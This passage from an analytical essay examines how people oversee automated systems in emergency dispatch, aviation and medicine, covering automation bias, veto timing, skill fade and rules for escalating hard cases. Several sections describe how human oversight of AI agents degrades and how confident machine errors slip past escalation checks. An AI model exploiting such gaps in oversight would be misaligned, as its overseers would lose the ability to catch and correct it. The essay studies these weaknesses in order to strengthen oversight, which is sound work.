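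Dispatchers who saw the advice followed it 80.9% of the time and overrode it in about 126 of 660 situations. If they had always followed it, the right patient would have come first in about 26 more situations, so by this measure their wrong overrides outnumbered their correct ones. The measure could be unfair to them, because a dispatcher who prioritized a patient with worrying symptoms but normal vital signs would count as wrong.

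The evidence for the benefit is fragile. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 (no effect) to 1.63. Spangler and colleagues filled in missing vital signs using a method with a random element, and they say that changing the random seed alone can make the result significant or not. They had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis.

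Dispatchers also knew when the system had given them no advice, and some appear to have tried again. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons because the dispatcher ran another comparison before sending an ambulance, and in 200 of those the first attempt had given no advice. Lee and colleagues rate MADLAD as having a high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns. MADLAD also covered only low-priority patients and did not test whether more of them survived.

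Swedish dispatchers pressed the button again to get advice, while Danish dispatchers seem to have made little use of theirs. Three differences between the trials could explain this. The Swedes asked for advice at the moment they had to choose. Following it did not require an extra vehicle, because one ambulance was going to somebody in any case. And the program's choice was right 72% of the time, while fewer than one in five of the Copenhagen alerts was right. Two trials are not enough to say which difference matters most.

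### Why people disregard good advice

Amann and colleagues suggest that Copenhagen's dispatchers did not trust the software. It raised many false alarms and gave no reason or confidence level for its alerts, so dispatchers had little except their own judgement to assess them. This explanation came from workshops that included two of the people behind the system. It is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

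The number of false alerts alone may explain the result, without any special distrust of machines. The group that saw alerts received 2,122 false ones and 318 true ones. Dispatchers would have recognised most of the 318 arrests anyway, so only about 30 alerts, or one in 80, pointed to an arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise have missed. A dispatcher who has seen dozens of wrong or redundant alerts may reasonably stop paying attention to them, which researchers call alert fatigue.

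Better accuracy would not necessarily solve the problem, because a risk score may correctly identify a patient as very ill without giving the doctor a reason to do anything differently. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes a test of such a score in an emergency department. The score predicted patients' outcomes at least as well as clinicians' intuition, but it changed the treatment plan for one patient out of 644. The clinicians who rated the score thought it added little.

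### When people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the opposite failure. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested for it in a simulated ward with a manikin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care physicians treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation, and could then revise the doses.

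Two of the six recommendations were deliberately dangerous, such as a large increase in the blood-pressure drug for a patient whose pressure was already high. The physicians said whether they would stop each recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

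The physicians stopped 83% of dangerous doses, which is a good argument for keeping them, but about one in six would still have reached the patient. They also stopped 29% of safe recommendations, which matters more as the system improves. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, these physicians would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Stopping a safe recommendation may do little harm when the physician's own plan is also sound. That would often be the case here, since the physicians' initial doses varied widely even for the same patient.

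Festor and colleagues tested extreme bad advice, but people do much worse when bad advice is plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the readers reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Reading mammograms is not urgent work, but the result is relevant to dispatchers because they are more likely to face plausible mistakes than absurd ones.

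The physicians in the sepsis study had no deadline, so the problem might be worse in a real emergency. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathologists' work, reports a rate of only about 7% for clear-cut automation bias. Time pressure did not raise that rate, but participants under time pressure relied more on the AI, and their performance fell further when it was wrong.

Low trust does not reliably protect people either. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

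### Getting people to follow only the good advice

Dispatchers can reject correct advice or accept incorrect advice. Measures that only increase their trust in the software make the first error less likely and the second more likely. A useful remedy has to help them judge when the advice is correct.

If a service raised the threshold to cut false alerts, the software would probably first miss the arrests with confusing descriptions, where dispatchers most need help. A service could instead show the alert only when the dispatcher is about to send less than the full response. In the Copenhagen data, that would remove about two-thirds of the alerts while keeping all 54 that pointed to a missed arrest. This would reduce interruptions but would not make the alerts much more believable, because only about one in 29 of the remaining alerts would be right. The dispatcher would also lose the chance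 of an earlier warning.

Software could highlight the words that triggered an alert. A dispatcher who saw that "snoring" had triggered it might ask about the patient's breathing again. Amann and colleagues argue that without this kind of explanation the dispatcher can only comply or refuse, and that patients might do better if the service removed dispatchers from the decision. That might be true for recognising cardiac arrest, but someone would still have to handle the other 99% of calls.

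Explanations can also mislead. The highlighted words may come from a second program that only approximates how the first one works. Amann and colleagues cite evidence that people given a more transparent model can be worse at spotting its errors, perhaps because they have too much to read. In the sepsis experiment, eye-tracking showed that physicians looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but did not look more at the explanations. They seem to have noticed that the dose was wrong without needing to know the reason for the recommendation.

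The Swedish program used red and orange markers to show its confidence in each choice. Its choice was right 78.5% of the time when it was confident and 67.4% when it was not, but dispatchers followed it at almost the same rate in both cases (81.7% and 80.3%).

A stronger signal worked better in a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained a serious planted error in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The ratings gave them something close to a second opinion, which may be more useful than a system's stated confidence in its own advice. But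 a dispatcher would have less time to look at the signal, and might learn to ignore it because there would be far fewer errors to catch.

Blomberg and colleagues write that they should have taught dispatchers more about the software to improve compliance. That might have recovered some of the missed cardiac arrests, but it could also have taught dispatchers to accept false alerts. Training people to be sceptical also has limits. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately flawed suggestions from ChatGPT still did significantly worse than those who received sound ones. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether it helped. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that simple warnings reduced AI's influence, but the participants were not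 experts and the medical task was simulated.

If a dispatcher has to decide before seeing the software's advice, the advice can't anchor her, but she may anchor on her own answer. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 clinicians had limited time to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, after many had already decided.

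Deciding before seeing the recommendation protected clinicians from bad advice, but it also meant they missed much of the benefit of good advice. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians who had chosen the right answer kept it 29 times and abandoned it twice. When the recommendation was right, clinicians who had chosen a wrong answer corrected it 15 times and kept it 51 times.

Overall, decisions were more accurate with recommendations than without any AI support, but chance may account for some of the gain. Even the answers that clinicians settled on before the recommendation appeared, which it can't have improved, were right 64% of the time, against 56% without AI support.

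Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a trial with 70 physicians and found that those who saw the AI's assessment first scored slightly higher than those who made their own assessment first (85% versus 82%). That difference was not significant, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as high as either group, so the trial mostly tested how well physicians use good advice. The physicians also spent more than ten minutes on each case, which is too long when a caller reports that someone has collapsed.

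Software can also suggest questions for a dispatcher to ask, without telling her what to conclude. *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* (Fotland, Berge and colleagues, 2026) tested such a program with 22 Norwegian nurses, who handled the same 15 simulated cases before and after getting it. Their score for medical quality rose slightly, from 6.83 to 7.16 out of ten, but they may have remembered some cases from five months earlier, and the developers had tuned the program on those same 15 cases. Their triage accuracy did not change significantly, and they became worse at collecting information about the patient's location, which an ambulance crew needs first.

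## Human veto over a system that acts by itself

A veto design relies on a person recognising a mistake and stopping it before it does damage, not on anyone following good advice.

### How much time a veto needs

To stop a system, an operator must notice what it is doing, understand that this is a mistake, decide to intervene and act. She has a real veto only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *T*,

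where *T* is the time between the first sign of the mistake and the moment when the harm becomes irreversible. If the steps take longer than *T*, the response is fully autonomous in practice, even if there is a large red button on the wall for stopping it.

Suppose an operator takes two seconds to notice a mistake, four to understand it, two to decide and one to act. She can stop a system that leaves her 30 seconds, but not one that leaves her five. If she is talking to somebody when the mistake begins and looks up half a minute later, she is too late for either system. A service therefore needs to know how often its operators would finish in time on an ordinary shift, which it can't learn from a demonstration by an alert operator who knows what is coming.

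Distance also reduces the time available for a veto. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* lists network lag, slow human reactions and missing information among the things that make remote supervision riskier. Cruise's remote staff, for example, connected only after the taxi had begun to pull over.

A designer can lengthen *T* by making the system announce its action and pause before acting, but the pause also delays correct responses. The system can't pause when an aircraft is about to hit something. Three aircraft safety systems give pilots between almost no time and about 20 minutes, and there is good evidence on how pilots use that time.

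### Two instructions over Überlingen

The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defence against mid-air collisions. The unit on each aircraft exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates whether any will come too close. It first issues a traffic advisory, which draws the pilots' attention to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". When both aircraft carry TCAS, their units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. In its basic form, TCAS is an approval design because the aircraft does not perform the manoeuvre unless a pilot flies it.

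On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner with dozens of schoolchildren on board and a DHL cargo plane were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the German accident investigators' 2004 report, a controller in Zurich who was covering two workstations alone noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew descended, but the Russian crew had already started down. When the Russian co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

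The Russian crew noticed and understood the TCAS instruction, and had 36 seconds after it, enough time to obey. They made the wrong decision because the controller and TCAS had given them opposite orders, and the regulations of the time were unclear about which took priority. The controller could not have resolved the conflict because his screen did not show the TCAS instructions to either crew.

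Their choice also undid the cargo crew's correct response. TCAS coordinates the manoeuvres of two aircraft, so a crew that rejects its instruction endangers the people on the aircraft that obeys. Few other overrides in emergency response work like this. A dispatcher who wrongly dismisses an alert, for example, harms the patient on that call but doesn't make another dispatcher's correct decision fatal.

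Crews had reacted inconsistently to such conflicts (Airbus, 2023), and the UN's aviation agency ICAO and national authorities decided that TCAS would take precedence over air traffic control. Guidance from the airlines' association IATA accordingly requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Pilots may still refuse if obeying would endanger the aircraft. In almost every other case, the rule removes the decision that took up the Russian crew's 36 seconds.

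### What pilots do with the warning

Pilots have not reliably obeyed TCAS advisories, even though the rule is clear. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check how aircraft moved after an advisory. The table shows their results eight seconds after the advisory and separates the two hardest kinds of instruction from the easier ones.

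| Response after 8 seconds | Climb or descend (270 advisories) | Level off (759 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 31% | 63% |
| Too weak | 39% | 28% |
| None | 23% | 4% |
| Opposite | 3% | 0.1% |
| Excessive | 3% | 5% |

Overall, pilots followed about 55% of the advisories correctly. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* repeats figures from an earlier version of the study, in which pilots followed only 38% correctly and flew 34% in the opposite direction. Most of that 34% was an artifact of the method. ICAO's standard model gives a pilot five seconds to react, and an aircraft flying level then needs about three more to reach the required rate of descent. A pilot who was climbing fast when the instruction came may still be climbing eight seconds later despite responding correctly. Once Michalski and Drozdowski allowed for reaction time and the limits on acceleration, the share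 of opposite responses fell to 1%.

The remaining failures still look serious. Of 38 aircraft that were flying level when TCAS told them to climb or descend, only two had followed correctly after eight seconds, and 24 had not responded. In five close encounters where the pilots followed an instruction to descend, the two aircraft passed an average of 393 feet apart vertically, compared with 250 feet in nine where they did not respond. These averages are rough because there were so few cases. In the closest case, a crew that had not responded to an instruction to climb passed within 24 feet of the other aircraft's height, although the two could have been up to a nautical mile apart horizontally.

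Radar can't show why a crew did nothing. Some crews probably had information that TCAS lacked. TCAS projects an aircraft's current path forward, so it may order a climbing aircraft to level off when the pilots were about to do that anyway. This would inflate the compliance rate for level-off advisories, because some pilots would have levelled off without one. A crew may also have seen the other aircraft and judged that it would pass safely. They would usually be right, since most encounters that trigger an advisory would not end in a collision. Fortune (2015) describes an earlier study by Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic agency, of more than 800 flights. About a quarter of pilots responded wrongly to a first warning and 36% to a follow-up, but none of these incidents led to an accident. Still, even when the other aircraft should pass safely, a pilot can't be sure that its crew will do what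 he expects.

### Letting the autopilot fly it

Airbus responded with an autopilot mode that, according to its *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, arms itself when TCAS issues a traffic advisory and flies the manoeuvre if a resolution advisory follows. It aims for a vertical speed slightly inside the range that TCAS requires, which avoids both weak and excessive responses. The pilots watch and can take over at any time. They can now veto an instruction that used to need their approval, so the aircraft still makes the correct manoeuvre if they freeze.

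Pilots seem content with this. In an Airbus analysis of more than 130,000 flights by its two newest long-haul types, crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. Airbus doesn't give the number of advisories or report what happened in the other 9%, so the figure measures acceptance and is weak evidence about safety. Still, a working autopilot should fly the manoeuvre accurately almost every time, and it would have to fail very often to do worse than the pilots in the Eurocontrol data.

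The veto is probably weak. A crew that suspected a mistake would have to check the instruction against what they could see, then fly a different manoeuvre, in the few seconds when the aircraft are closest to colliding. If the other aircraft's TCAS instruction was coordinated with theirs, abandoning their half of the manoeuvre would recreate the conditions of the Überlingen collision. Taking over is more useful when the autopilot fails to follow the TCAS instruction, because the pilots can then fly it themselves. This failure is much easier to notice than a wrong instruction, since they only have to check that the vertical speed enters the green zone on their display.

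Airbus has also reduced the number of advisories with another function. When TCAS issues a traffic advisory and the aircraft is nearly at its assigned height, the function slows the climb or descent so that the more urgent warning is not triggered. This seems the best of the three remedies where it applies, because it gives the pilots and the autopilot time they would not otherwise have.

### Pulling up at the last moment

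Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or focused too hard on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites a US Air Force estimate that such crashes caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force has used since 2014, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot.

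Older systems only warned the pilot. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may pull the wrong way. Auto GCAS needs no response, although the pilot can override it or switch it off beforehand.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source version for other aircraft, explains why avoiding the collision comes last. If the system can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, a pull-up could drive it into the ground, so the system does nothing. And if it keeps interfering with normal flying, pilots will turn it off and lose its protection.

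An ambulance service accepts many false alarms to avoid one missed cardiac arrest. Auto GCAS puts more weight on avoiding false alarms, because a pilot who disables it after one may later crash when it could have prevented the accident. To find out how long the system could wait before acting, its developers had pilots fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The "nuisance budget" is the interval between that limit and the last moment at which a maximum-effort recovery would clear the ground. Auto GCAS must act within this interval, which the developers measured in time instead of height.

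This makes the veto almost useless against a fatal mistake. If the system fails to pull up when it should, the pilot has no time to notice and correct the failure. If it pulls up correctly and he overrides it, he will probably die. The override is useful only when the pull-up is needless. In most cases a needless pull-up would merely spoil his manoeuvre, though it might be dangerous with another aircraft just above.

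Even so, the pilot keeps a great deal of control, because all of his time to act comes before the system triggers. He can turn away from the ground at any point until a crash is almost unavoidable, and the system takes over only if he has not. Two chevrons on his display move together as that moment approaches.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli arm said in December 2026 that it had saved at least that many, when she announced that Israel's air force would install it. The US Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, had earlier counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest rescue in July 2020. One of the pilots was a student who had passed out in a hard turn. He came round as the system was levelling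 the wings and then pulled harder himself.

Counts of lives saved usually deserve some suspicion because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The late trigger makes these counts more believable, because a pilot who has passed the point where other pilots would pull up was probably not about to recover. Air Combat Command also reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. If those were independent trials, the record would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.18%, but test crews choose their conditions, so that limit may not apply when a student loses consciousness in flight.

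Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did most to earn their trust in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Too much trust was also a concern. Pilots who believe that Auto GCAS will always save them may fly lower and more aggressively, and could use the chevrons on their display to judge how close to the ground they can go. The designers assumed that pilots would keep flying exactly as before.

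### The King Air that announced its pilots were incapacitated

Garmin's Autoland system is for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. Once active, it chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts its planned actions by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A passenger or pilot can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes its first use in a real emergency, on 20 December 2025.

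A twin-engined King Air had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin lost pressure, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. The low pressure triggered an automatic emergency descent. The Air Current reports that Autoland engages after that descent mode has run for some time, which seems to be what happened. A recorded voice then reported "pilot incapacitation" to the control tower at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport and said the aircraft would land in 19 minutes.

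Neither pilot was incapacitated. The aircraft's operator said the pilots chose to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud over mountains with ice forming, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They monitored the system and were ready to take over. Autoland landed the aircraft safely, and a crew flew it out the next day at 11,000 feet.

The diagnosis was wrong but the response was reasonable, and the two can come apart because a landing suits more than one emergency.

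| | Autoland takes over | Autoland stays off |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots unconscious | They probably survive | They probably die |
| Pilots conscious | A closed runway and some confusion | They handle the fault themselves |

Given these outcomes, the system should take over even if the pilot is probably conscious. Cruise's taxi also misclassified its situation, but its standard response was dangerous in the situation it was actually in. A designer who can't make the diagnosis reliable may do better to look for a response that is tolerable under every diagnosis that might be true.

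The veto makes this approach even safer. Only a conscious pilot can switch Autoland off, so the people able to use the veto are mostly those for whom the system has misjudged the emergency. Garmin can therefore have Autoland activate on fairly weak evidence. But a pilot can also be conscious and impaired. At 23,000 feet, someone whose oxygen mask has failed can become confused within minutes while feeling well, and might switch off the system that would save him.

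The mistaken message disrupted other flights. The controller believed the aircraft had no working radio, and he held other traffic because the airport was closed and he could not say when it would reopen. A pilot flying nearby had heard someone on the emergency frequency explain, apparently through an oxygen mask, that the cabin had lost pressure, but the automatic broadcasts continued. The company called the Garmin system "binary (all-or-nothing)". The crew could accept the landing along with the false announcement, or reject both. A button for "pilots conscious, continue landing" would have let them correct the system's mistake about their condition without giving up the automatic landing.

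The crew did not use their veto, but that does not show it was unnecessary. They had about 19 minutes, so the time condition was easily met until the last moments before touchdown, and they would have had good reason to act if the aircraft had lined up with the wrong runway. However, an outside observer cannot tell from an unused veto whether the pilots were checking every turn or had stopped thinking. The evidence that this crew was checking comes from their employer's statement. There is no such statement for the 91% of Airbus crews who left the autopilot on, so we cannot tell whether they were checking either.

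### Bainbridge's ironies

All three systems rely on the pilot being able to take over when needed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes this less likely. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The operator has to watch a machine that usually works, then take over when it fails in a way its designers did not foresee. Because operators no longer do the ordinary work, they get little practice for taking over.

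Each part of the objection lengthens one step of a veto. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work on long, quiet watches, during which attention lapses and operators notice problems later. An operator who steps in suddenly also has to work out what the process has been doing for the past hour, which an operator already in control would know. Bainbridge noted that some plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, and an emergency rarely allows that long. Finally, skills fade, so the operator acts more slowly and less accurately.

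As the autopilot handles more advisories, pilots get less practice at flying them by hand. Michalski and Drozdowski's data contain 1,256 first advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would meet one roughly every ten years. If the autopilot flies nine out of ten of them, the pilot might never fly one by hand in a whole career, and any that the pilot does have to fly may come when the autopilot is broken.

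The best-known recent evidence on how quickly skills fade comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel during an examination. It includes only the 1,443 examinations done without the software. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards.

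That is a loss of about a fifth within three months, among doctors who were still performing every examination themselves. Somebody who only watches might lose more. But the study compared two periods without randomisation, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. It also measured visual searching, and a pilot's or dispatcher's skills may fade at a different rate.

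Even a real loss of skill may be worth accepting. Suppose dispatchers become six percentage points less accurate when they work alone, and must do so for a quarter of calls because the software is down, as it was in Copenhagen. The loss averages 1.5 points across all calls. The software would make up for this if it improved accuracy by two points on the other three-quarters. If it were down for only one call in a hundred, an improvement of less than a tenth of a point would be enough. Bainbridge would reply that the calls left to people are not a random sample. If the software fails on the hardest ones, a small loss of skill could do far more harm than the average suggests.

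*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the objection to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, and states it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than its supervisor can read them, and after approving dozens of harmless steps she stops reading closely. Developers who supervise coding agents, for example, start to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

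The paper also describes a feedback loop. If developers train a system on its users' approvals, a tired user who accepts a fluent but bad plan trains the system to produce more like it. This would be worse under a veto than under approval, because doing nothing counts as consent. The record would be the same whether the operator had checked the action and agreed with it or had not been looking. An emergency service that retrained its software on actions nobody stopped would therefore be treating unchecked actions as correct.

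*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of the evidence it reviews concerns writing, coding and office work. That evidence supports the claim that people who rely on AI practise and check less, but it doesn't show how much this affects someone supervising an emergency, who may be more alert because of the stakes. However, Bainbridge's mechanism doesn't depend on AI agents, and the TCAS figures show that trained professionals often respond badly to rare events, even with a clear rule and a loud warning.

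### Drills and manual practice

Pilots already train for the rare event of a TCAS advisory, yet almost half of real advisories still get the wrong response. Airbus cites training programmes that recommend practising the TCAS procedure at least once every three years, which would give the pilot in the earlier example about three drills for every real advisory.

Overly easy drills may be part of the explanation. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that training covers crossing advisories, which send an aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time. In the same survey, about 5% of the pilots who had been in an incident where the crew did not follow an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years, so a complete lack of recent training probably can't explain most of the failures. In the radar study, airline pilots followed 59% of advisories correctly and business-jet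 pilots 40%, which suggests that training and company procedures may matter, though the two groups differ in other ways.

Automating the manoeuvre has made the training longer. Airbus crews must learn the procedure both with and without the new autopilot mode, because it may be missing or broken on the aircraft they fly that day. Bainbridge predicted that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training. Simulators can teach operators to respond faster to known emergencies and perhaps to reason better about unknown ones, but she also noted that they can only reproduce faults somebody has thought of.

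Drills can also cause emergencies, as when an unannounced exercise led to Hawaii's false missile alert. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in a system's output to see whether its supervisor catches them. This would measure attention better than asking supervisors whether they feel alert, and a service could give those who miss errors a break or retraining. But in a live control room, somebody would have to stop planted errors from sending real ambulances to the wrong address, so most services would be wiser to use simulated calls.

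Regular work without the machine does more to preserve skill, because it includes ordinary cases in their full variety. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, along with moving people between assisted and unassisted work. The drawback is that some patients get the less accurate service. If unassisted dispatchers were two points less accurate, handling one call in ten without software would lower average accuracy by 0.2 points, which might be acceptable if it keeps people able to cope with a failure. Switching off a system like Auto GCAS for practice would be absurd, and it is also unnecessary because its pilots fly the aircraft by hand all the time.

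That last point may be the best answer to Bainbridge's concern about operators who stand by while a machine does the work. Auto GCAS leaves the work to the pilot and keeps the machine on standby, where it doesn't lose skill or concentration. An ambulance service could do the same by letting dispatchers classify every call and having software step in only when they were about to send far too little help. This arrangement gives up the machine's advantages in ordinary cases, so it suits tasks that people already do well most of the time. It can't help with earthquake warnings, because no person is quick enough to do the ordinary work.

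### Deciding in advance

Santoro proposes that in military targeting, people set the rules beforehand and then watch the results. This approach could also replace the veto in emergency response. In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, he argues that human intervention late in a crisis is too slow and inconsistent to be a reliable safeguard. Experts would instead decide beforehand what counts as a risk and which constraints are absolute.

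In one of his examples, an AI system that ranks police calls by predicted risk turns out to have been sending officers disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods. Giving a human more time to veto each decision wouldn't solve this, because each might look reasonable on its own and the bias is visible only across thousands of them. Overriding the system one call at a time would shift police from one place to another without correcting the data or the measure of risk that caused the problem.

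The aircraft systems mostly support him. The pilots who flew towards the ground to find their own limits were deciding, months or years ahead and with time to think, when a machine should take control from people like them. People also chose the order of the three rules, and their choice is debatable because it accepts that some pilots will die in cases where the system was unsure. After Überlingen, regulators settled for future crews a question that the Russian crew had to answer in seconds. But years after the rule that TCAS comes first took effect, pilots still have to carry it out, and they often do so badly. The rule works better when the autopilot carries it out.

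However, rules set beforehand are only as good as their designers' foresight. Cruise's rule for pulling over after a crash didn't account for a woman under the taxi. Santoro asks why the designers failed to anticipate the case. That is the right question for improving the next version, but it doesn't help the person already in danger. Designers can partly make up for what they didn't foresee by adding a rule for uncertainty, such as the one that makes Auto GCAS do nothing when its sensor data is unreliable. That rule is safe because a pilot is normally flying the aircraft. Autoland can't safely do nothing once it has taken over from an unconscious pilot, and neither can an emergency line that no longer has dispatchers on duty.

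## Escalation of hard cases from the system to a person

Escalation leaves the routine calls to software and keeps dispatchers for the difficult ones. This looks like a way to keep the benefits of both, because nobody overrules the machine on the calls it gets right and a person still hears the strange ones. Whether it works in a real emergency depends on three conditions:

- The system recognises that the case is hard.
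- A person is free to take it.
- The handover leaves enough time to act.

### When to hand a case over

The classic rule for choosing which cases to escalate comes from C. K. Chow. In 1970 he analysed pattern-recognition machines that could decline to classify an item, such as a smudged character, instead of guessing. Researchers call this the reject option. In its simplest form, the machine should hand a case over when

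probability of error × cost of an error > cost of handing over.

Suppose that misclassifying a call does 100 units of harm and passing it to a call-taker does four, mostly by taking up her time. The software should then escalate any call that it has more than a 4% chance of misclassifying. If the chance is 3%, acting alone does three units of harm on average, so the software should handle the call itself. If the chance is 10%, acting alone does ten units on average, so it should escalate. For a possible cardiac arrest, where a mistake might do 1,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to 0.4%, and a person should take the call in both cases. A service that gives more weight to missed emergencies therefore needs more people to take escalated calls.

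Chow's rule puts the same price on every handover, so it ignores whether the person would do any better on this particular case. A newer method, learning to defer, takes that into account. As Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, explain, developers train a gate that assigns each case to the machine or the person so that whoever decides makes as few errors as possible. With a charge for the person's time, the gate should escalate when

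P(machine wrong) > P(person wrong) + cost of handing over / cost of an error.

Suppose a bad line garbles a call. The software has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a dispatcher who hears the same noise has a 28% chance. Escalating is worth the dispatcher's time only if it lowers the chance of error by more than four percentage points. Under Chow's rule, the system would escalate the call because the software's 30% chance of error is well above 4%. Under learning to defer, the software would handle the call because the dispatcher would lower the chance of error by only two points.

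Training the gate requires past cases for which the developers know the machine's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. A service could collect these for chest pains and road accidents, but it would have very few for cases the system was not designed for, which are a large part of the reason for keeping a person involved.

### Confident errors

Escalating only low-confidence cases misses the mistakes a system makes with high confidence. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as a confidence score. The score was a useful guide to accuracy on school mathematics problems but nearly useless on medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

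No threshold on that score could have fixed this, because the unanimous wrong answers had the same score as the unanimous right ones. A rule strict enough to escalate them would have escalated every question. Both models were small, and today's best models would presumably make fewer such errors, but a lower error rate wouldn't necessarily make the remaining errors easier to detect.

A system's overconfidence can also go undetected. In the setup Saketos and colleagues study, the system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If early luck makes one kind of answer look reliable, the system stops escalating that kind and receives no further evidence about it. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the worst about any confidence level with few reviewed cases, so it escalates more at first. On the medical questions, a rule that took the confidence score at face value led to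 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their algorithm.

An emergency service could get similar protection by sending dispatchers a random sample of the calls that its software classifies with high confidence. Suppose the software handles 950 such calls an hour without a person and gets one in 200 wrong. If dispatchers also listened to 2% of them, they would hear 19 calls an hour and find a mistake about every ten hours, but miss roughly 50 others in that time. Over a few weeks, this would be enough to estimate the error rate, but it would help few of the callers affected by mistakes.

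Physical systems make confident errors too. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled all 3,871 cars that used its fifth-generation software because they could drive at speed into freeway lanes closed for construction. According to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the recall notice said the cars may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. A car that doesn't recognise the zone would not refer it to a person.

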